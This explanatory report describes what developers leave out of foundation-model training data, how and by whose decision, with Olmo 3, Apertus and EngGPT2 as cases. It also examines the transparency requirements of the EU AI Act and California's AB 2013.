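# Transparency about what was left out of a foundation model's training data, why, and who decided

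## How data and human judgments are selected for a foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to many uses, such as answering questions or writing code. Its developer trains it in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text or other data from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with smaller sets of examples, ratings and rewards. At both stages, people choose what to include and therefore what to leave out.

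An exclusion is any decision that keeps data out of training. It can take four forms. A developer may never collect the data, or may collect and then remove them. It may keep them in its corpus, the collection it assembles for training, but give them so little weight that the model rarely or never trains on them. It may also hold them back to test the model on material it was not trained on. Anyone with both the raw web crawl and the finished corpus can identify the pages a developer removed, but pages it never collected appear in neither.

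Developers of the most capable commercial models publish little about these choices. The fullest accounts come from groups that release their data. The fullest of these, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), describes how the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built a family of language models. Commercial pipelines probably share the main steps, but their thresholds and lists may be quite different.

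To see how the steps affect a single document, suppose a garden shop in Slovakia publishes a page in English on storing dahlia tubers over the winter.

### Crawling, opting out and licensing

Most pretraining text comes from the web, where programs called crawlers follow links and save the pages they reach. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, and Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that outsiders do not know how these crawlers discover pages or which pages they fetch first. Ai2 is more open about where its crawls start. Its crawler for academic PDFs began with academic sites and paper repositories, and a later crawl drew on hand-made lists of sites that the team considered valuable. A crawler with such a list might never reach the garden shop, even though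 nobody made a decision about that shop in particular.

A site can also refuse crawlers, usually through robots.txt, a small text file at a fixed address that lists crawlers by name and the pages each should not fetch. OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot, and Common Crawl's is called CCBot. The file is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it. Since 2025, a site can also add a line to the file, called a Content Signal, that permits some uses, such as search, and forbids others, such as AI training.

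The site owner often does not choose the settings in this file. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Between 0.70% and 3.82% of them opted out of AI training, depending on the country, and the default settings of platforms and hosting companies produced 15% to 78% of those opt-outs. On the shop platform Shoptet, which preselects a ban on AI training, 62.4% of Slovak shops carried the ban. Where owners had to switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of sites had one. If the garden shop uses Shoptet, its page may well carry an opt-out that the owner has never seen.

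The effect of an opt-out depends on its wording. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks CCBot rarely enters the archive or anything that developers build from it. Lawenda compared lists derived from Common Crawl with a random sample of registered Slovak domains and found that the lists miss about a third of the opt-outs. Shoptet's line forbids training but not fetching, so Common Crawl can save the dahlia page, and each developer who uses the archive chooses whether to train on it. A developer whose software looks only for the names of blocked crawlers will overlook the line.

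Developers also differ over whether to honour refusals made after the data was collected. The team behind Apertus, an open model from Swiss public institutions, applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to crawls from 2013 onwards. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that this removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages. The team looked up the files of the largest domains only, and treated data as usable where it found no file. That default greatly affects how much data is kept. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) found that excluding domains known to object removed roughly 2% of a large dataset of web pages and images, while keeping only domains whose robots.txt file was on record would have removed roughly 96%.

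*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without opted-out pages and concluded that developers can currently train capable models without those pages. However, its experiments were limited to a scale that a university can afford, and the paper warns that the gap between the two kinds of model could widen as more sites opt out.

Developers license or buy other data, and price and contract terms determine what they leave out. For the second Apertus release, Xu and colleagues used no paywalled sources and left out data with non-commercial, research-only or share-alike licences. Ai2 found a promising set of mathematics texts, but it carried licence restrictions because its makers had used Meta's Llama models, so Ai2 generated its own version with a different model.

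### Filters

A raw crawl consists largely of spam, fragments and copies. The counts that Ettinger and colleagues give for web documents show how little of it reaches the model:

| Step in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl releases up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Filters for address, length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
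| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mixture | 3.15 billion |

The early filters are crude. A blocklist of web addresses removes spam and adult sites, then a classifier, a small program that sorts documents, keeps only those that contain English. Limits vary between developers. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on a small model that runs on the user's own device, requires a score of at least 0.65 for English and a length of 50 to 100,000 words. Slovak menus and product names around the dahlia text could lower its English score below such a threshold. The MobileLLM-R2 developers also kept the quality filters that came with the datasets they reused, so people outside the project wrote some of its rules.

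Deduplication, the removal of copies, can take out most of what the early filters leave. In Olmo 3, two thirds of the documents that had passed the first filters were exact copies. Near-duplicate removal cut the English web data behind the French-English model in *Gaperon* (2025) by 80%. These figures overstate the loss of information because one copy normally stays, though it may not be the original publisher's. Ai2 kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-copies, so if a gardening magazine had reprinted a shop's dahlia advice, the shop's page could be removed and the magazine's kept.

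Ai2 then scored text for quality, using a classifier trained to distinguish text that resembles chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions from ordinary web text. "Quality" here means similarity to those examples, so a shop page full of prices and delivery terms might score poorly even if it contains sound advice on tubers.

Developers also filter data for safety and privacy. The *Apertus* team scored documents in nine languages for toxicity and dropped the highest-scoring 5% in each, so every language lost the same share regardless of how much toxic text it contained. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports using a model to find "policy-prohibited data", a category that depends on whose policy is applied. To protect personal data, Apertus's software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers and kept the rest of the document. Ai2 instead removed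 whole PDFs that contained sensitive personal details, unless the document was of a type that people normally publish. This rule keeps a research paper that lists its authors' employers but removes a bank statement. It removed 4.9% of the PDFs that remained at that stage.

### Weights and tests

Only about a third of the web documents that passed filtering for Olmo 3 reached the final mixture. Ettinger and colleagues sorted all the filtered documents into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, which gave 480 groups, and then set how often each group would appear in training. In their worked example, they leave out the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic and include the top 5% seven times.

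To set the topic weights, the team trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and scored each on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They used these results to predict how other mixtures would score and searched for the best one. The chosen mixture gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software. When the team changed the benchmarks, the preferred mixture changed too, so whoever chooses the benchmarks strongly influences what the model is trained on. A topic such as gardening could easily be lost in this process. Ettinger and colleagues attribute a slight fall in general-knowledge scores to the emphasis on science and technology.

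Readers rarely learn who made decisions of this kind. *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its statement of contributions credits Mayee Chen with developing the mixing method and running the experiments during an internship at Ai2, and David Heineman with designing the small-scale measures of performance. It does not attribute the share of any one topic to anyone.

Developers also search their data for text that matches a benchmark and remove it, because a model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory. Ai2 did this in the later, smaller part of pretraining, where it removed more than 60,000 examples from a single reading test. A page about dahlias that contained a benchmark question could therefore stay in the first part of training but be removed from the second. The team also did not run four of its benchmarks until the models were ready for release.

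### Human judgments, user data and synthetic data

After pretraining, the developer teaches the model how to respond, using demonstrations, which are example answers to copy, and comparisons, which rank one answer above another. When people write, correct or rate these answers, their work is called human feedback. At this stage, a developer can leave out people as well as text. It might hire no raters who speak a particular language, tell raters to skip certain questions, or discard ratings from people who disagree with the majority. Conversations with users are another source, and the developer decides whose to use and which subjects to drop.

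Much of this material is now synthetic, meaning an AI model generated it. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took many of their prompts from real chatbot conversations and other public collections, and used other developers' models to write most of the answers. For the comparisons, they paired answers from a strong model with deliberately worse ones, so no human rater had to choose between them. If the generating model lacks knowledge of a subject or refuses to discuss it, training on such data can create the same gap in the new model, and another company will have made the decision behind that gap.

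The team then filtered the results, removing examples with non-commercial or unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, mentions of other model developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". It also cut back simple greetings and requests for images, because it judged informally, using a small handmade test, that the model behaved better with fewer of them.

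### Why developers leave data out

Eight reasons account for most exclusions.

- Developers drop text of low quality because they expect it to make the model worse.
- Every token costs computing time, so a developer with a fixed budget cannot use everything it has, and may find a small source not worth the effort.
- Copyright, licence terms and opt-outs can make data unlawful or risky to use.
- Privacy is a reason to remove names, addresses and records that people never meant to publish.
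- Some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to possess at all.
- Dangerous knowledge, for instance instructions for making weapons, may be lawful to read and still be something a developer does not want its model to learn.
- Fair testing requires that benchmark questions stay out of training.
- Commercial interest matters too, as when OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to build competing models.

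Several of these reasons could explain the same missing page. The dahlia page might be absent because of a platform's default, a language threshold, a reprint or a low score, and the finished corpus would look identical in each case. For any exclusion, a reader may want to know what the developer left out, why, and who decided. A complete, searchable list of the contents answers only part of the first question. A reader can use it to check whether a given item is missing, but not to discover missing items that nobody thinks to look for, or to tell what the developer removed from what it never had. Orr similarly notes that knowing what is in a dataset offers little insight into why it is there or how anyone could contest it.

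### Levels of disclosure

Disclosure can of course go further than a list. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish two levels of documentation and three of access to the data themselves. They did not devise the scheme for exclusions in particular, but it extends to them readily:

| Level | What the developer provides | What it could reveal about an exclusion |
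|---|---|---|
| Dataset information (1a) | Size, sources, and steps of cleaning and filtering | The kinds of data that a filter targets, if the developer describes the filter |
| Supply-chain information (1b) | Origin, consent, licences, vendors, contracts and data workers | Contract terms that kept data out, and some of the people involved |
| Membership access (2a) | A yes or no for a given document | The absence of that document |
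| Subset access (2b) | Samples, or some of the datasets or the prompts that generated them | The rarity of a kind of text, if the sample is large and random |
| Full access (2c) | The entire dataset for one or more parts of training | Everything absent from that dataset |

Only the documentation levels can include the reasons for decisions and the names of the people who made them. The summaries required by EU and California law also belong at these levels. But readers must take this documentation on trust. Shen and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to verify such statements from the trained model alone, and questioning a model cannot show whether people gave consent or what data workers earned.

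Access to the data gives firmer answers, but mainly about what is missing. The owner of the garden shop could use a membership query to learn that the dahlia page is missing, but not which step removed it. The query might also find the magazine's reprint and report that the page is present. Full access shows what is absent from the final corpus, but to see which step removed it, an outsider also needs the data from before each step. Ai2 partly meets this need by releasing both its cleaned pool of about 9 trillion tokens and the mixture of about 6 trillion drawn from it, so that anyone can compare them.

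Shen and colleagues also distinguish between checking whether a developer used the data it disclosed and checking whether it disclosed all the data it used. The second check is much harder for anyone who does not already know what to look for, and it is the one needed to verify a claim that data was excluded. A single matching document in the corpus can disprove a developer's claim that it left out a certain kind of text, but confirming the claim requires searching everything the model was trained on.

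## Documentation formats and the models that publish their data

Confirming that something is absent from a corpus takes a lot of searching, so it helps greatly if the developer recorded the decision to exclude it. In 2018 and 2019, several groups of researchers designed standard forms for documenting how a dataset or model was made.

### Datasheets, data statements, nutrition labels and model cards

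The best known of these forms is the datasheet. Manufacturers of electronic components supply a sheet describing each part's test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset makers do the same by answering questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and upkeep.

The form includes direct questions about people. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) goes through the form part by part and lists "Who created the dataset and on whose behalf?" and a question about the personnel who collected the data. A template excerpt in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) adds "Who funded the creation of the dataset?"

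The form is weaker on exclusions. Gebru and colleagues ask "Is any information missing from individual instances?" and want the reason, but they tell the dataset's maker not to count information removed on purpose. They cover deliberate removal under cleaning, where "removal of instances" is one example in a list of processing steps, and the maker need only describe the step. A developer could therefore answer every question truthfully without giving a reason for any filter.

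Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements in 2018 to document language datasets. Each statement opens with a curation rationale, in which the dataset's maker explains which texts were included and what the selection was meant to achieve. This comes closer to explaining why texts were left out, although the maker is asked only about inclusion. The maker also describes the speakers and the annotators who labelled the text. For human feedback data, these descriptions would help readers see whose judgments are missing.

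The dataset nutrition label, which Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed in the same year, gives a quick summary of a dataset, including its source and statistics on its variables. It suits tables of figures better than trillions of words of web text. The model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes who developed a finished model, what it is for and how well it performs. It has a section on training data, but its designers accepted that developers might not be able to complete that section.

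These formats are now standard references, but how often developers complete them is less clear. Datasheets and model cards have more than 2,000 citations each, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, has adopted model cards. Datasheets seem to have had less effect on daily practice. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) tries to fill in their categories automatically from existing descriptions of datasets, but this method cannot recover reasons that nobody wrote down. In October 2026, the survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* was still urging organisations to require a datasheet for every training dataset they add to their registers. It recommends recording decisions in the datasheet so that the next user does not have to reverse-engineer them.

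### Olmo 3, filter by filter

The developers who publish the most today release technical reports along with their data and code, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry, which covers the updated version 3.1, lists the base model's training data as released and their use as documented. Ai2 (2026) has since released Olmo Hybrid, a smaller model with a different internal design, but the Olmo 3 report traces the data from the raw crawl onward. For Olmo 3, Ai2 also released the programs that filtered, deduplicated and mixed the data, along with training logs and intermediate versions of the model.

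For the early filters, which left about 38.7 billion of the 252.6 billion web documents, Ettinger and colleagues break the loss down by filter:

| Filter | Documents removed (billions) | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 2.3 | Spam and adult sites |
| Length | 103.4 | Very short and very long documents |
| Symbols | 56.5 | Documents with too few letters and digits |
| Repetition | 32.1 | Documents that repeat themselves |
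| Line rules | 7.1 | Documents with nothing left after the removal of stock phrases and lines full of numbers |
| English | 6.2 | Documents that score below 0.65 for English |
| Sentence rules | 9.3 | Documents with fewer than five sentences, or with too many odd ones |
| Quality classifier | 0.0 | None at this stage |

Filtering by length removed far more documents than any judgment about content did, and about 45 times as many as the blocklist of addresses. Yet the report describes the rejected documents only as very short or very long. To find the limits, a reader must check the code or DCLM, an earlier open dataset whose filters Ai2 largely copied. The line rules would delete a phrase such as "items in cart" from the garden shop's page and keep the advice on dahlias, as long as the page still had at least five sentences.

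The team's general reason for this stage is to reduce the collection to a manageable size. It reports a specific test for only one group of filters, the sentence rules. Ai2 tried the rules from another dataset, MADLAD-400, and kept the only two that improved the data.

The last row shows zero because the quality classifier removed nothing and only gave each document a score for use in the later mixing. This scoring took about a quarter of the computing time at this stage.

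The figures also contain a small error. The removals add up to 216.9 billion documents, but the starting and finishing totals differ by 213.9 billion. The percentages Ettinger and colleagues print beside the counts fit a starting total of about 256 billion. The discrepancy hardly matters for the model, and a reader can find it only because Ai2 published every line.

Web text fell from 8.14 trillion tokens in the cleaned pool to 4.51 trillion in the final mixture. Mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion to 152 billion because the team repeated them. Wikipedia and Wikibooks shrank from 3.7 billion to 2.5 billion, presumably because the small-scale mixing experiments gave them a low weight. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone set out to cut them.

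Those weights depended on a program that sorted web pages by topic. In a test on 20,000 documents, the program agreed with the reference label only 76% of the time. It recognised about 80% of the pages on home and hobbies, so roughly one in five of those pages would have received another topic's weight.

Ai2 explained some of its PDF exclusions more fully than others. It collected 238 million PDFs, and 160 million remained after it extracted the text and dropped most non-English and spam documents. Removing near-copies left 156 million. A privacy filter then removed about 8 million, and Ettinger and colleagues explain its purpose, its rule and the cases that shaped it. A final round of filtering removed about 40 million. They list the criteria for this round, such as tables making up more than 30% of a document or numbers more than 20%, and give low quality as the reason, but they do not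 explain why they chose those limits.

As for who decided, the report credits ten people with acquiring data for the base model and fourteen with curating it, with five names on both lists. It does not link any name to a particular filter, and it warns that people worked across teams. Anonymous annotators helped work out which types of document people normally publish, and two of Google's Gemma models then applied the privacy criteria to individual PDFs. Where several web pages had exactly the same text, the software kept one arbitrarily, so nobody chose which publisher's copy to keep.

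### Apertus and EngGPT2

The Swiss team behind Apertus publishes its training data mainly by naming the public datasets it started from and releasing the code that turns them into the training corpus (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). Anyone who wants to inspect the corpus has to rebuild it, which is possible only while the source datasets remain available.

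The record is strongest on compliance. To apply opt-outs to old crawls, the team ranked websites by how much text they contributed and checked the robots.txt files of the top million English domains and the top million non-English ones. The team also lists the crawler names it searched for in those files. The project names two lawyers from the Swiss firm Vischer among its advisers, and they wrote a separate legal assessment, so readers can identify at least some of the people behind the legal reasoning.

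Hernández-Cano and colleagues also explain where they chose not to filter. They left personal data in mathematics and code because their rules for finding it raised too many false alarms there. They did not run the toxicity filter on sets of educational pages, which they considered selective enough already. They applied quality and toxicity filters to at most 20 of the corpus's 1,811 languages, because the amount of text in other languages drops off quickly.

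The report explains the toxicity filter less well. The team trained it on text that an earlier project had scored for five kinds of harm, including religious bias and violence, and treated any text scoring above zero as toxic. The classifiers are public, so anyone can check how a page scores, but the report gives no reason for dropping the top 5% in each language rather than 2% or 10%.

One appendix covers possible Swiss data that the team had not used in pretraining, which nobody could have learned from the corpus itself.

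EngGPT2, a model from the Italian technology company Engineering Group, shows what documentation looks like when EU law is the main concern. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) explain in *EngGPT2* that they relied on the makers of public datasets for ordinary cleaning and added a filter for copyright. It looks for four kinds of evidence:

- an address on a list of news, broadcasting, academic and book publishers, such as bbc.co.uk and nature.com
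- signs of a book or article, such as chapter headings and tables of contents
- copyright symbols and phrases such as "All rights reserved"
- the standard identifying numbers of books and papers.

The filter combines these signals into a risk score. It found at least one signal in 23.74% of records. A threshold of 0.3 would exclude 18.8% of the corpus, and a threshold of 0.4 would exclude 5.9%. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report both results "for transparency", but their appendix on filtering does not state which threshold they used, the most important number for a reader who wants to know what the model was trained on.

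These figures are also hard to reconcile with the statement in the appendix that the team removed every address on a listed domain. News and media sites alone account for 7.88%, apparently of all records, which is more than the 5.9% that the higher threshold would exclude.

The signals are also only loosely related to what owners want. Many small businesses have a copyright line at the foot of every page, so the dahlia page could get a higher risk score even if its owner would be glad to see it used. Blocking a publisher's whole domain would also remove any openly licensed articles on it. An owner who finds that the filter missed something can email the company, which promises to leave the material out of future models.

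### How common open training data are

Few developers publish this much. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name only a handful of groups, including EleutherAI, LLM360 and BigScience, as exceptions to the usual practice of releasing a model without its data.

The best figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's download records. It covers the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Trained annotators read each model's card and any accompanying paper to see whether the developer had named the training datasets and whether the public could obtain them.

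| Training data | 2022 or earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The percentages are shares of downloads, so one popular model can count for more than hundreds of obscure ones. Most of the remaining downloads presumably went to models with only a general description of their data, such as "web data".

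The decline is large, but part of it may come from how the annotators classified adapted models. They judged an adapted model only on the data its maker had added. Under their instructions, a copy of Olmo 3 compressed to run on a laptop, with no data added, would count as "not disclosed", even though Ai2 has published everything. Compressed models' share of downloads rose from almost zero in 2022 or earlier to 12.2% in 2025. The rule can also overstate openness, because a model built on one with secret pretraining data counts as open if its maker published the small dataset used to adapt it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the decline reflects greater secrecy among developers who pretrain models.

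A developer can also reach the top category by naming public datasets, without describing any filters used to exclude data. Hugging Face hosts only models that people can download, which leaves out the leading commercial systems. The share with open data must be considerably lower across all the models that people use.

### What a published record can miss

Even the best records have gaps, partly because teams write them after the work is over. Ettinger and colleagues mention that they arrived at their privacy rule "through iteration", but they describe the final rule and give little information about what earlier versions would have removed. The training mixtures that Ai2 released are also reconstructions of the data the model was trained on.

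Some awkward facts remain in these tidied accounts. The Olmo 3 team worked out its first topic weights on DCLM's data because its own web collection was not ready, and expected the results to carry over. The Apertus team changed its mixture during training as better filters became available. These details are useful because they show that timing, as well as principle, influenced the choice of training data.

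Released code gives exact thresholds but rarely the reasons for them. Ai2 required a score of 0.65 for English, and the reason in its report is that DCLM did the same. The developers of MobileLLM-R2 also use 0.65. The threshold may well be a good one, but a reader looking for the argument behind it first finds that projects use it by convention.

A developer that reuses a dataset inherits its exclusions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of ways to tell whether a model was trained on a given text, traces the web pages used for the previous model, Olmo 2, to the dataset DCLM. DCLM's makers filtered a raw crawl with rules modelled on those of another dataset, RefinedWeb, then removed copies, scored what was left and kept the top 10%. Ai2 started from that 10%, so its staff made no decisions about most of the web.

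For Olmo 3, Ai2 went back to the raw crawl, which removed much of this dependence. But it still took its lists of banned words in web addresses from RefinedWeb and FineWeb, and its report does not explain why any particular word is on them. It also reused a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so later articles are missing from that source, although the web crawl runs to the end of 2024.

EngGPT2 depends even more on other people's choices. Going by the proportions that Ciarfaglia and colleagues report, about 45% of its pretraining tokens came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English. The makers of FineWeb-Edu had Meta's Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on 450,000 of the ratings, and discarded about 92% of the original dataset. The copyright filter, which gets most of the attention in the EngGPT2 report, removed far less. EngGPT2's code data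 also came from a dataset made by others, who had processed opt-out requests only up to February 2023.

Supporters of open data reasonably respond that when the data are public, other people can find what the developers did not report. The raw material for the web part of Olmo 3's training data is also public, and Ai2 put the computing cost of the early filters at about $11,300. A university group could afford to rerun them with a different length limit and see which of the removed pages would be kept.

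Outsiders already use the data in ways that closed models do not allow. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) searched a public index of Dolma, Ai2's corpus, for texts that might explain the confidence expressed in a model's output. The study could examine both pretraining and post-training data for the Olmo models, but its table of sources lists no pretraining data for a version of Llama 3.

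The same study treats version 1.7 of Dolma as the pretraining data of Olmo 2. But according to *OLMo-Detect*, Olmo 2 took only academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedia text from that version, and its general web pages came from DCLM. A search of the Dolma index could therefore miss a web page that the model had trained on. Researchers need to know exactly which version of the data a model used before they can draw conclusions about what was excluded.

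Developers cannot responsibly publish some of the data they exclude. The Olmo 3 pool contains only the PDFs that passed the privacy filter. Outsiders can search it for bank statements the filter missed, but they cannot check whether the filter wrongly removed millions of harmless documents, because publishing the rejected files would expose the people the filter was meant to protect.

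## What the law requires developers to publish

Ai2 and the Apertus team chose to publish their records, but two laws now set a minimum for developers that would rather not. The European Union has required a public summary of training content since August 2025, under Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act, and California has required a similar statement since January 2026, under AB 2013. Legislators designed both laws to show what went into a model, so readers mostly have to infer what developers excluded.

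### The EU template

The AI Act covers every developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including those that give their models away under open licences. Each must complete the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and post it on its website by the time the model is released in the EU. The summary covers all stages of training, from pretraining to post-training. The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed", and the Commission relied on those words when it decided how much information to require.

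The form has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, gives the latest date on which it collected data, and describes the languages and types of content. It also ticks a size band for each kind of data:

| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
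| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The upper limit of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the lower limit. Olmo 3's cleaned pool and its smaller final mixture would both fall in that band, and so would a corpus of 2 billion tokens. The bands also describe the data after processing, so a reader cannot use them to calculate how much the filters removed.

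The second part covers six groups of sources:

| Source | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the others |
| Private datasets from third parties | Whether it licensed data from rightsholders, and in which media; for other private datasets, the names if they are publicly known and a general description if not |
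| Pages that its own crawlers collected | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the period of collection, the types of site, and a list of the main domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated the data |
| Other sources | A description in prose, for instance of offline material or human feedback |

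A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. If a developer drew 6 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 180 billion tokens. Olmo 3's training data contains 2.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so a developer with a similar mixture would not have to name either.

A developer that used only part of a large dataset must also "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts". This is the closest the Commission comes in the form to asking about filters, and it sets no minimum level of detail. A developer that filtered as heavily as Ai2 could probably comply by writing that it selected text for quality and variety.

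The list of domains is the most specific requirement. A developer must name the top 10% of the domains it crawled and used, ranked by the amount of content it took from them. Small and medium-sized companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If each had crawled a million domains, a large developer would list 100,000 and a small one 1,000. A small garden shop's website would almost certainly be missing from both lists, even if both developers had trained on it. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell the owner of an unlisted domain, on request, whether they used its content.

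The rule has a large gap because it covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had someone else crawl for it. The Commission treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that takes all its web text from that archive can name it, link to it and list no domains.

A developer that ticks "No" for the questions about user data is stating that it left out that entire category, which is one of the clearest facts about exclusion that the form can yield. A developer that ticks "Yes" has to describe the services involved, but not whose conversations it dropped or which subjects it avoided.

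The Commission's synthetic data field excludes AI models that only clean or enrich data. It would not cover Ai2's use of Gemma to screen PDFs for privacy or the Llama 3 ratings behind FineWeb-Edu, although both teams relied on another company's model to decide which documents to drop. Developers must also describe human feedback, but they need not report who the raters were, what instructions they received or whose ratings the developer discarded.

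The third part, on data processing, deals with exclusions most directly. Developers must describe how they respect opt-outs, including which opt-out protocols they honour. The owner of the garden shop might learn from this whether a developer reads the line that Shoptet adds to robots.txt files. Developers do not have to state in this field how much data they removed, though the Apertus team chose to report it. The field refers to measures taken "before and during data collection", so developers do not seem to have to explain how they treat later refusals.

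Developers must then describe in general terms how they keep out illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. They can mention blocklists, keywords and classifiers without detailing their internal practices. The Commission specifies that the measures in this field do not include "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". Length limits, language thresholds, quality scores and topic weights are all selection practices, so developers do not have to describe most of the kinds of filter that shaped Olmo 3.

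The omission is deliberate. The Commission explains in the notice that it weighed the public's interest against trade secrets and chose to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". It also hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination, but this is hard to do without knowing the filters. For example, a company with Slovak customers could learn from the summary that a model's training data included Slovak, but not that a strict English threshold had removed pages that mix the two languages.

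### Deadlines and fines in the EU

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, so the public may not see summaries for many older models until then. If the developer of an older model cannot recover some of the information, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, it must identify and justify the gap. The Commission requires reasons only for these gaps in the summary, not for leaving data out of training.

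A developer that trains a model further must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially change the summary's content. A company that modifies another developer's model reports only the data it added and links to the original summary. A reader who wants to understand what was left out of an adapted model's training data may therefore have to follow a chain of summaries, each with its own gaps.

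The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's guidance, a developer that fails to publish a summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office may check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it will not investigate whether the developer used a particular work. A copyright owner who wants to find that out has to try mediation or the courts.

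### California's AB 2013

California's law applies to generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 and available to people in the state, whether free or paid. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, sets out twelve items that the summary must include:

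1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points or labels
5. whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
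8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of people without identifying anyone
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them, and for what purpose
10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues
11. the dates on which the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation.

Item 9 is the most useful for a reader interested in exclusions because the developer has to give a purpose, but legislators weakened it before passing the bill. The June 2024 version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), called for "a description of any cleaning, processing, or other modification". The final text requires developers to state only "whether there was any", along with its purpose. The June version would also have made developers publish sample values from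 their data and the date they last used each dataset.

The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, told the committee that consumer confidence in AI must start with "the selection of training data". The final text requires developers to disclose little about how they make that selection. A developer that removed examples reflecting "Chinese political values", as Ai2 did, could report that it had cleaned its data to improve the quality of the model's answers, which would give readers no reason to suspect a political filter.

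Item 9 also covers only changes made "by the developer", so a developer in the EngGPT2 team's position would have to report its own copyright filter but not the much larger cuts already made to the public datasets it used.

The definition of training includes testing and validating, so a developer may have to list the data the model learned from together with benchmark questions that the developer carefully withheld from it. Unless the developer explains the difference, a reader could mistake the withheld questions for data the model learned from.

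The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and military or national security systems available only to a federal body. It has no exemption for small companies or open models. It also has none for trade secrets, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*.

The law also names no enforcer and no penalty. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), published in the newsletter Popular AI, a State Assembly committee expected enforcement under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. The state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor the statements. The state could therefore act against a developer that publishes nothing, or one whose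 statement it considers inadequate. It is still unclear what counts as adequate, and Crowell & Moring ask whether a phrase such as "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough.

According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators adopted the "high-level" standard as a compromise, in place of a stricter duty to describe each dataset, and recognised that a developer's choice of datasets might itself be confidential. But the firm says a single summary of all the datasets would arguably defeat the law's purpose, because a bare list of sources would not show who supplied which data.

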